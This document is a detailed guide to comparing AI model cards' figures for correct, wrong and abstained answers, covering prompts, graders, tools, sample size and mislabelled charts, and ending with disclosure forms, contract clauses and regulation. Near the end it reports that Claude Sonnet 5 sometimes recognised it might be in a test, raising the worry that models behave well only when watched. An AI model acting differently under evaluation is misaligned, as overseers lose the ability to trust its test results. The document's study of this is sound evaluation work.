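Two model cards can each give the full split between correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions and still not be comparable. One developer may have used a more cautious prompt, a stricter grader or harder questions. Before comparing two sets of figures, a reader should look for six things in each card:

1. Instructions: the exact prompt, and whether it told the model that it could abstain.
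2. Grading: who or what graded the replies, how hedged replies counted, and how often the grader agreed with people.
3. Conditions: search and other tools, reasoning effort, any second model that could take over, and replies that safety filters blocked.
4. Questions: the name and version of the test, how its makers chose the questions, and whether the model could have seen them in training.
5. Sample size: the number of questions and the margin of error.
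6. Labels: whether each chart agrees with the text, and whether a high bar is good or bad.

### Instructions

The prompt can affect the error rate more than the choice of model does. In Kalai and colleagues' Nature experiment, GPT-5-mini got 21% of SimpleQA questions wrong with no scoring rule and 77% wrong when the prompt told it to guess.

A card that mentions only that the model was free to abstain doesn't show how strongly the prompt encouraged abstention. *Knowing When Not to Answer* compares a standard prompt, which doesn't encourage abstention, with an extreme one. The extreme prompt warns that any wrong answer will have terrible consequences and that the user will go to prison if the model makes mistakes, and it asks the model to answer only if it is "super confident". A developer could use either prompt and truthfully report that the model was free to abstain.

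Reported rates also depend on how the questions are worded. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a set of more than 60,000 made-up terms and names, such as "Octave of Florian", and checked that none appeared in a very large collection of text. They counted every reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination, because there is nothing true to report about a made-up term. Six open models hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether the thing existed, but on 33.4% of questions about what it meant, which take for granted that it is real.

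A change of wording can reverse the ranking of two models. On a smaller set of made-up terms, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated on 2.8% of the existence questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.7%. On the meaning questions, Pro did slightly worse than Flash, at 35.0% against 33.2%.

### Grading

Graders define abstention differently. Suppose the right answer is 1912 and a model replies, "Possibly 1912, but I'm not sure." SimpleQA's rules allow that reply to count as correct. The grading prompt in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* doesn't, because it forbids hedging in correct answers. If the reply had said 1913 instead, the same prompt would count it as an error, not an abstention.

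*Abstain-R1* (2026) has a grading prompt for answerable questions that marks a plain "I don't know" as incorrect. An error rate from that grader would include abstentions, which a SimpleQA error rate excludes, so a reader who compared the two would badly misjudge a cautious model.

Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA's original grader gave inconsistent verdicts on several kinds of reply. One question asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer, Juan Guzmán. The model replied that it couldn't find him in the databases it had access to and suggested his name might be slightly different. A grader could call that an abstention or a false claim about a real player. Other inconsistent verdicts were about correctness, such as whether "180 stars per hour" was close enough to a reference answer of 200.

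In Moon's study, a small change in how the grader identified abstentions lowered one model's score from −27 to −54.

#### Checking the grader against people

A card should report how well its grader matches human judgment. Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide whether each reply abstained, and checked it on 120 replies against four graduate student annotators, including one of the two researchers. For each annotator, they compared how often the model and that annotator agreed with the other three. The model did at least as well as the annotator in all four comparisons, a "winning rate" of 100%.

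That is good evidence that the model could replace one of the annotators, but it doesn't show that the model graded all 120 replies correctly. If the annotators often disagreed with each other, the model could often disagree with them too and still qualify to replace one. To estimate how far grading mistakes might shift an error rate, a reader needs the number of disagreements in each direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the models under test, so it graded its own replies.

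The task was easier than most factual grading because the grader only had to recognise an abstention, not compare an answer with a reference. Still, the label "abstention" covered a wide range of replies, including some that broke an unfamiliar term into parts and guessed at its meaning. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 11 (17.2%) contained false information about related things. With so few replies, the true share could be between about 10% and 28%. An abstention rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model avoids saying anything false.

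Graders that detect hedging may be harder to trust than graders that detect plain abstention. The hedging prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts any caveat or opposing argument as hedging, so a correct and confident answer with one qualification could count as hedged. The study also tests whether model graders change their scores when someone pushes them towards a different one.

#### Changing the grader

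A leaderboard's grader can change while its questions stay the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the grader for AA-Omniscience from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. Most models' scores on the firm's overall Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and the largest change was a gain of 2.7 points for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

Those figures don't show how much AA-Omniscience scores changed, because the firm also changed the graders of two other tests and updated a fourth at the same time. AA-Omniscience is also only one part of the index, so a change of several points there could barely affect the total.

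### Conditions

#### Search and other tools

Web browsing can roughly halve an error rate. Mashable's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, which reports incorrect information in up to 5.8% of replies with web browsing and 10.9% without it.

A chatbot with web search could have a lower error rate because it answers more questions correctly, abstains more often, or both. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often abstained on made-up terms, probably because the search returned no matches. A reader needs the rates of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions to tell why the error rate is lower.

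Tools can affect scores even more in tests of other skills. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark found that OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the benchmark's standard set.

#### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. When asked about made-up terms, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b hallucinated on about 47% of questions at low reasoning effort and about 29% at medium effort, averaged over four kinds of question. But Jung and Gonen counted only replies that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often hit the length limit before reaching one. The two averages may therefore cover different questions. A card should report unfinished replies separately, because they are neither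 answers nor abstentions.

The effect can also be small. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% at its "max" setting and 67% at "xhigh" on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience.

#### A second model that takes over

Some products route certain questions to another model. thezvi complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Claude Fable 5 are sent to the older Claude Opus 4.8 for a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions. Artificial Analysis marks its entries for several Claude models "Default Fallback", and readers can look for labels like this when comparing rates.

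In Anthropic's June card, Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, got 73.4% of AA-Omniscience right, and Opus 4.8 got about 58%. If Opus 4.8 answered a typical tenth of the questions instead of Fable 5, accuracy would fall by roughly 1.5 points and abstentions would rise by about as much. The error rate would barely change, because Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both got about 21% wrong. The product would look slightly less knowledgeable and slightly more cautious, even though Fable 5 itself had not changed.

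#### Refusals on safety grounds

A model, or a filter around it, may refuse a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one. If the grader counts that refusal as an abstention, the model appears unable to answer a question that it may be able to answer correctly.

A few such refusals can make a model look better. Per 1,000 questions, Mythos 5 got 734 right and 209 wrong, and declined 57. Suppose a filter blocked 30 of the 1,000 at random. The model would lose about 22 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate, the share of non-correct replies that are wrong answers, would fall from 79% to 70%. A reader could easily take that drop as a sign that the model is better at declining questions it would get wrong.

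The number of refusals can change without any change to the model. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" for its cybersecurity filters while it works to reduce false alarms. Once it narrows the margin, the model may answer some software security questions that the filters previously blocked. The effect on ordinary factual questions is probably small, because Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 rarely refused benign requests. Still, if a card reported safety refusals in their own row, readers would not have to guess at their effect.

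### Questions

#### Sets built from a model's failures

A test made from questions that one model got wrong will make that model look bad. Anthropic used tests like this in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, and warned readers about the bias. It wrote two sets of 500 prompts, one asking for tools the model didn't have and the other referring to missing files or conversations, then kept prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate.

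*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Opus 4.6 avoided hallucinating only 26.0% of the time on the missing-tool prompts, compared with 61.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 84.8% for Mythos Preview. Prompt selection may explain much of Opus 4.6's poor result, so the 59-point gap between it and Mythos Preview doesn't show how much better the newer model is on ordinary requests.

Factual tests can have a milder form of the same problem. When several SimpleQA questions relied on the same source, Haas and colleagues preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This puts those three models at a disadvantage on SimpleQA Verified compared with any model not used in the selection.

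#### Wrong reference answers

Haas and colleagues also removed ambiguous questions and corrected wrong reference answers. They reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score after each stage of the work:

| Stage | Questions left | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Fewer repeated questions, a better mix of topics, and no sources on sites that restrict AI crawlers | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Conflicting sources resolved for answers that aren't numbers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
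| Conflicting sources removed for numerical answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| A range of acceptable answers for each number | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Easiest questions dropped | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Resolving conflicts and accepting ranges raised the score by 4.4 points, and dropping the easiest questions lowered it by 2.8. A reader who saw only the first and last scores, 55.1 and 55.6, might conclude that the errors in SimpleQA hardly mattered.

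The acceptable ranges give the clearest measurement because the number of questions stayed at 1,073. That change alone added 1.9 points to the F-score, about the accuracy gap between OpenAI's two small models in its SimpleQA comparison. An F-score doesn't show how many of the corrected grades had been errors and how many had been abstentions, but a wrong reference answer usually causes a correct reply to be graded as an error. Wrong references therefore tend to inflate error rates most for models that know the true answer.

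#### Revised versions

A test can keep its name and become harder, as AA-Omniscience did with version 1.1. Anthropic made similar changes between its cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. For ECLeKTic, a multilingual test from Google, the earlier card used only questions in the language of their source article. The later card added translations of those questions into 11 other languages, which are harder because the model has to use a fact from an article in one language to answer a question in another. Anthropic also replaced its test of questions with false premises with a harder one because the older version no longer distinguished between its models. For both tests, a reader can compare the two models using the rates in the newer card, but can't compare rates from one card with rates from the other.

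#### Leaked questions

If a model has seen the questions and answers in training, it will get more of them right without being any more reliable on new ones. Benchmark makers can check for this by comparing scores on public and private questions. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, the average difference across 86 models was only 0.2 points. Artificial Analysis also reports a correlation of 0.991 between the two sets of scores, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

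Both the correlation and the average difference are necessary. If every model had gained ten points from leaked questions, the correlation could still have been nearly perfect, but the average difference would have been ten points. An average over 86 models can still hide an advantage for one of them, so a card for a single model should give that model's own two scores.

Some developers run their own checks. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the April card, reports that Anthropic left out one benchmark because it couldn't cleanly separate the questions from the training data. Anthropic also altered the questions in a chart-reading test so that the model couldn't have memorised them, and Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead.

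### Sample size

A test is only a sample of the questions a developer could have asked. If p is the error rate as a fraction and n the number of questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

Margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

| Questions | Margin for a 25% error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.7 points |
| 3,000 | 1.5 points |
| 4,326 | 1.3 points |

A developer needs four times as many questions to halve the margin. Repeating the same questions averages out the randomness in a model's replies, but not the luck of which questions are on the test. If Anthropic's 100Q-Hard has 100 questions, as its name suggests, the 27.0% error rate for Mythos Preview could have a margin of nearly nine points.

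The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which they may not be. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions in the original SimpleQA about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that had learned a list of those dates could gain up to 2.7 points of accuracy from those questions, about twice the margin in the last row of the table.

#### Why the same questions give a more precise comparison

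Suppose Model A gets 25% of 1,000 questions wrong, and Model B gets 22% of a different 1,000 wrong. The margin of error for the three-point difference is about 3.7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Model A may have been given harder questions.

If both models answer the same 1,000 questions, an unusually hard set raises both error rates, and most of that effect disappears when a reader subtracts one from the other. Only the questions on which one model was wrong and the other wasn't contribute to the difference:

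| | B wrong | B not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 190 | 60 |
| A not wrong | 30 | 720 |

If b is the number of questions that only A got wrong and c the number that only B got wrong, the margin for the difference is:

1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

With 60 and 30, the margin is about 1.9 points. The difference is still three points, but chance is now an unlikely explanation. The margin is narrower because the models make many of the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, using the same questions would not change the margin.

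A reader can't calculate this from two error rates, because 250 and 220 errors could overlap in many ways. The card has to give either the 60 and the 30 or the margin for the difference. The error bars that cards usually print around each model's score are too wide for this purpose, so two models whose bars overlap may still differ by more than chance would explain.

### Labels

These checks don't help if someone reads a chart backwards. One reader of the Mythos Preview card noticed that two of its chart captions seemed to contradict the text.

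The chart for questions with false premises had the caption "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview had the highest bar, at 80.0%. But in the text, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the most consistent model and the most likely to push back. The charts for missing tools and missing context had the caption "Hallucination rate", and Mythos Preview again had the highest bars, at 84.8% and 93.8%, but Anthropic wrote that it had the lowest hallucination rate in both.

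The captions were almost certainly reversed. Anthropic explained that Opus 4.6's hallucination rate was unusually high because of how it had chosen the prompts, yet Opus 4.6's bar for missing tools was only 26.0%. A bar that low fits the explanation only if the bars show how often a model did not hallucinate. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reads all three charts this way.

Anthropic's next card, for Claude Opus 4.7, is consistent with this. Mashable's article on the card reproduces a chart of the "false premises honesty rate" and reports that Mythos Preview rejects false premises 80% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* also ranks Mythos Preview above Opus 4.7 on questions about made-up facts.

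It is less clear whether Anthropic ever corrected the original captions. The April 8 changelog doesn't mention them. jc-aiwiki lists another round of corrections on April 14 but doesn't describe what changed.

A clearer label might not have prevented every misreading. Opus 4.7 replied without a hallucination to 89.5% of the missing-tool prompts and 91.8% of the missing-context prompts. Mashable described these figures as hallucination rates of around 90%, then called them similar to OpenAI's rates of 5.8% to 10.9%. The correct hallucination rates for Opus 4.7 are 10.5% and 8.2%. These look similar to OpenAI's, but the similarity means little because Anthropic counted invented tools and files, while OpenAI counted replies with incorrect information.

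Readers should also note the date of the version they used of a card or post, because scores and test conditions can change. Anthropic revised its Fable 5 card two days after publication, correcting the model's name on several figures and changing the effort level at which the model scored best on one test from "max" to "high". It also changed a test condition stated in the Opus 4.8 card from a one-million-token limit to an unlimited budget. Fortune reports that OpenAI raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published post, and changed a score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 83% to 80.5% and back. OpenAI said adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal.

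## Writing the disclosure and who can require it

A developer that has graded a model's answers to factual questions already has most of the information a buyer needs. The disclosure form below has three tiers, ordered from least to most work for the developer.

| Tier | What the developer prints | Field it comes from | Question it answers for a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts of correct, wrong, abstained and partly correct replies | Factual benchmarks; medical studies that give inconclusive results their own row | How often will the model mislead me, and how often will it leave me without an answer? |
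| 1 | Test conditions and margins of error | Medical reporting checklists; survey statistics | Can I compare these figures with another model's? |
| 2 | Scores at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, with the rule in the prompt | Decision analysis; exams with negative marking | Is the model worth using, given what a mistake costs me? |
| 2 | A forced-answer run, cross-tabulated with the ordinary run | Diagnostic testing | Does the model decline the right questions? |
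| 3 | A risk-coverage curve | Selective classification | How many questions can it handle at an error rate I accept? |
| 3 | A reliability diagram, with the number of answers behind each point | Weather forecasting | When it states 90% confidence, is it right nine times in ten? |

Tier 1 should accompany every accuracy figure on a test like SimpleQA, since it takes no extra runs. Tier 2 takes four more runs, one for each penalty, which adds 4,000 replies on a 1,000-question test. The run with no penalty can double as the forced-answer run if its prompt forbids abstaining.

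Tier 3 may need no further runs. If the developer also asks the model for a confidence rating with each forced answer, the developer can draw both charts from the 11-row table described earlier. Asking for a rating may change some answers, so the card should state which run produced the ratings.

### The form filled in for Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic discloses more about Sonnet 5's factual errors than most developers do about their models, but most of the form is still blank. "Empty" means that the card's section on factual hallucinations doesn't include that item.

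| Tier | Field | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 46.9% |
| 1 | Wrong | 26.5% |
| 1 | Abstained | 26.6% |
| 1 | Partly correct | Empty |
| 1 | Test | AA-Omniscience, 41 topics; version and part empty |
| 1 | Number of questions | Empty |
| 1 | Margin of error | Empty |
| 1 | Exact prompt | Empty |
| 1 | Grader, and its agreement with people | Empty |
| 1 | Search and other tools | None |
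| 1 | Model version | Final snapshot, with safeguards |
| 1 | Reasoning effort | Empty |
| 1 | Refusals on safety grounds | Empty |
| 2 | Scores with the penalty in the prompt | Empty; the net score of 20 applies a penalty of 1 after the test |
| 2 | Forced-answer run | Empty |
| 3 | Risk-coverage curve | Empty; one point, at 73.4% coverage and a 36% error rate among answers |
| 3 | Reliability diagram | Empty |

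Without the number of questions, readers can't tell how precise the error rate is. If Anthropic used all 6,000 original questions, the margin of error is about 1.1 points. If it used only the 600 that Artificial Analysis had published, the margin is about 3.5 points, and the true rate could be from 23% to 30%. The 41 topics don't settle which set it used, since Jackson and colleagues counted 42 in the full test.

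Anthropic could easily fill in both fields. For MASK, the honesty test reported next in the same card, it gives the number of prompts (904) and 95% confidence intervals. It almost certainly has the prompt, grader and effort setting on record too, so only tiers 2 and 3 would take new work.

### What to ask a vendor

A buyer can send the form to a vendor as it stands. If that is too much, five questions cover most of it:

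- On how many test questions was the model right, on how many was it wrong, how many did it decline, and what was the prompt?
- Which model will answer our users, and does another one ever take over?
- How did the results change when you told the model that an error costs three points, or nine?
- Does your interface return a probability or a confidence rating, so that we can set our own cutoff?
- How long before you change the model will you tell us, and can we test the new one first?

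*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the structure of a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government. The clause combines notice of a model change, access to the successor model, and tests that the buyer runs. Zava concedes that a private buyer has less bargaining power than the GSA.

### A small test on the buyer's own questions

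No published test has the buyer's mix of questions. A few hundred real ones are enough for a useful check:

1. Draw 300 questions at random from past requests, before looking at any model's replies, and have a specialist write the reference answers.
2. Put them through the product with the exact prompt that staff or customers will use.
3. Repeat the run with an instruction to answer every question.
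4. Have two people grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.
5. Calculate each model's score with the buyer's own penalty.

An example in the Sonnet 5 card shows why the prompt has to be the buyer's own. During training, a user asked for the total price of three water heaters from an online shop and told the model to reply with only the dollar figure. The model had no tools to look up the price. Its reasoning included guesses of $8,200, $8,700 and $7,497 and the phrase "massive uncertainty", but it answered $8,400. The released model may do this less often. But a company that tells its software to return only a number removes the model's easiest way to abstain, so the 26.6% abstention rate on AA-Omniscience may not apply to that software.

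Suppose a model answers 210 of the 300 questions, getting 12 wrong, and declines the other 90. Its coverage is 70% and its error rate among answers is 5.7%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. Of all 300 questions, the model gets 66% right and 4% wrong, so at a penalty of 3 it scores 66 − 3 × 4 = 54, and the buyer gains from using it. If it then gets 40 of the 90 declined questions right in the forced run, 44% of its abstentions were needless, and a looser prompt may be worth trying.

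### A contract clause on error and coverage

A contract that limits only the error rate lets the supplier comply by declining hard questions. If it sets only a minimum coverage, the supplier can comply by guessing. The clause needs both, along with a rule for luck. One for a 5% error rate at 70% coverage could read:

> Each quarter, the buyer draws 500 questions at random from the previous quarter's requests and submits them to the live service. The service must answer at least 350 of them. An independent grader checks the first 350 answers, in the order the buyer drew the questions. The service passes if 10 or fewer are wrong. If 25 or more are wrong, the buyer may withhold payment or terminate the contract. If 11 to 24 are wrong, the parties repeat the test on a new sample.

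The clause leaves a gap between 10 and 25 wrong answers because 350 answers are a small sample. If a simpler clause failed the service whenever more than 5% of the sampled answers were wrong, a supplier with a true error rate of exactly 5% would fail about half the time. Under the longer clause, that supplier would pass outright about 4% of the time and face termination about 5% of the time. A service with a true error rate of 2% would pass on the first sample about nine times in ten. Each repeated test adds another chance of a wrong verdict, so the contract should cap the number of repeats.

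The coverage floor needs some slack too. To answer 350 of 500 reliably, a service needs a true coverage of about 74%.

A service that barely met both limits would give 66.5 correct answers and 3.5 wrong ones per 100 questions. The buyer benefits overall as long as a wrong answer does less than 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If wrong answers do more harm than that, the buyer would do better to ask for a lower error rate and accept less coverage.

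The contract also has to specify the prompt and the grading rules, and it should override the vendor's standard terms, which may disclaim any promise of accuracy. The GSA's clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein.

### What regulators can require now

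None of the rules below yet requires a developer to publish how often a general-purpose chatbot answers wrongly and how often it abstains. US federal agencies come closest to requiring this, because they can ask for the figures as a condition of buying.

| Rule | Does it reach error and abstention rates? | When it applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy, for high-risk systems; abstention only if the chosen metric includes it | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | National authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems |
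| EU code of practice, documentation form | No; the form has no field for test scores | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | No; its required test reporting concerns catastrophic risk | Since January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | No; it too concerns catastrophic risk | January 1, 2027 | State attorney general |
| US budget office memo M-26-04 | Agencies may ask for accuracy and honesty scores | Since December 2025; lapses in December 2027 unless renewed | Each agency, through its contracts |
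| GSA contract clause | The government may test truthfulness; the vendor owes no set figures | Since October 19, 2026 | Contracting officers |
| NIST guidance | It advises on reporting accuracy and errors | Voluntary | Nobody |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 13 covers the instructions that come with a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants or assessing credit. In them, the provider must state the level of accuracy it tested, the metrics, and any known circumstances that could change the result. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Its third paragraph (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 15.3*) repeats that the instructions must declare the accuracy levels and "the relevant accuracy metrics".

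The provider therefore chooses the metric. Based on the figures in Anthropic's card, Sonnet 5 was right on 46.9% of all questions and on 63.9% of those it answered, and a provider could call either figure "accuracy".

Technical standards could close this gap without a new law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the European Commission to request standards for the high-risk rules "without undue delay". If a standard defined accuracy for question-answering systems as the tier 1 counts, it would achieve most of the form's purpose.

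The same regulation postponed the rules until December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a high-risk system, as the marked-up text of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows.

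Article 25 gives some leverage to a company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model. The company and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply, and under the amended Act, a breach of this duty can now bring a fine. The company could use that agreement to ask for error and abstention counts.

National authorities enforce most of these rules. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole charge where one company makes both the model and the system, except in areas such as law enforcement and the courts. It can order access to a system, fine a company for giving misleading information, and add penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

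#### The EU code of practice

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and its transparency chapter includes a model documentation form. The form has fields for the model's architecture, size, intended uses, training data, computing power and energy use, but none for accuracy or error rates.

Developers keep the form for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models, but don't have to publish it. Those companies are entitled to documentation that gives them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. They could argue that a 26.5% error rate is a limitation, but the Act's list of minimum contents includes no test results. Developers of the most powerful models must also document their evaluation results for the AI Office, with a focus on systemic risks such as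 weapons and loss of control.

#### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. With each new frontier model, they must publish a short report covering details such as its supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers may put all of this in a model card. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

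New York's RAISE Act also requires safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers. A company could comply with both laws without publishing anything about wrong answers to factual questions. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU code, described briefly in the Sonnet 5 card, likewise covers systemic risk.

#### US federal procurement

Memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets rules for federal agencies that buy language models. Agencies must request a model, system or data card from every vendor. Vought, who directs the White House budget office, notes that these cards often contain benchmark scores, but the memo doesn't require any particular score.

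An agency that wants more may ask for scores on honesty or accuracy "when provided with ambiguous versus straightforward questions". It may also ask for the system prompts that govern how the model responds when reliable information is incomplete. Together, these powers seem to cover most of tier 1 and a forced-answer run. Agencies can also use vendors' answers to choose between bids, if they announce this in advance, and can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

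The underlying principle requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Read literally, this duty doesn't cover SimpleQA's questions, because reliable information exists and the model just doesn't have it. A wrong answer would still breach the separate duty to be truthful.

Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must amend existing contracts before extending them, but only where practicable. The memo also exempts national security systems. The Department of Energy (2026) has since turned the memo into a mandatory purchasing policy with its own documentation standards.

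The GSA's clause goes further on testing by allowing the government to run automated tests of a model's truthfulness and suspend its use at any time, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially degrades the truthfulness of the model's outputs.

That duty is hard to apply without a baseline, which the tier 1 counts would provide. The parties would also need to agree on a penalty for wrong answers to judge a change like the one from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, which gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones.

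#### NIST

In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises developers to consider false positive and false negative rates when they measure accuracy, and to pair accuracy figures with realistic test sets and details of the method. A January 2026 draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. Agencies and companies can choose to adopt these documents, but they bind a developer only if a contract or another rule requires it. A buyer who wants tier 1 could cite them in a contract, but would still have to spell out the three counts.

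### Objections to mandatory reporting

Buyers want one ranking. A form with 17 fields doesn't supply one, but each buyer can make one from it by choosing a penalty for wrong answers and sorting the models by net score. A single public ranking uses the same penalty for everyone, and the choice of penalty can reverse the order of two models, as it does for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Many readers will still look only at the first number, so if a card leads with a single figure, it should be the net score, with the penalty stated beside it.

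Developers will also optimise whatever they have to publish. Reporting errors and coverage together blocks the easiest ways to game the results. If a developer improves both on new questions, users benefit.

The harder problem is that a model may behave well only when a question looks like a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned it might be in a test in about 6% of its behavioural audits, and that invented scenarios and real use could largely be distinguished by the model's internal activity. Those audits used simulated situations, not trivia, and Anthropic saw only modest effects on behaviour. But short trivia questions are easy to recognise as tests, even if they are kept private. Testing the model on a buyer's real requests is a better defence, which is a reason to have the contract clause as well as the model card.

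Cost is a weak objection to requiring tier 1 but a fair one to requiring the other tiers. The computing is cheap for a large lab, as Kalai and colleagues spent under $2,800 on their whole Nature experiment. Graders' time costs more. In the buyer's test above, two graders who spent two minutes on each of 600 replies would need 40 hours between them, and long replies would take longer because someone has to check every claim. The law should therefore require only tier 1 from most developers. The European Union already lets smaller companies file simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems, and a reporting rule could make a similar allowance for the other tiers.

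Finally, developers could pick penalties that make their models look better. Fixing the penalties at 0, 1, 3 and 9 for everyone prevents most of this, and the tier 1 counts let readers estimate the score at any other value. Developers could still choose a favourable test or prompt, or drop a test after disappointing results. Readers cannot tell, for instance, why Anthropic cut its closed-book tests from three to one. A rule could require developers to keep reporting any test they have used before or explain why they dropped it.
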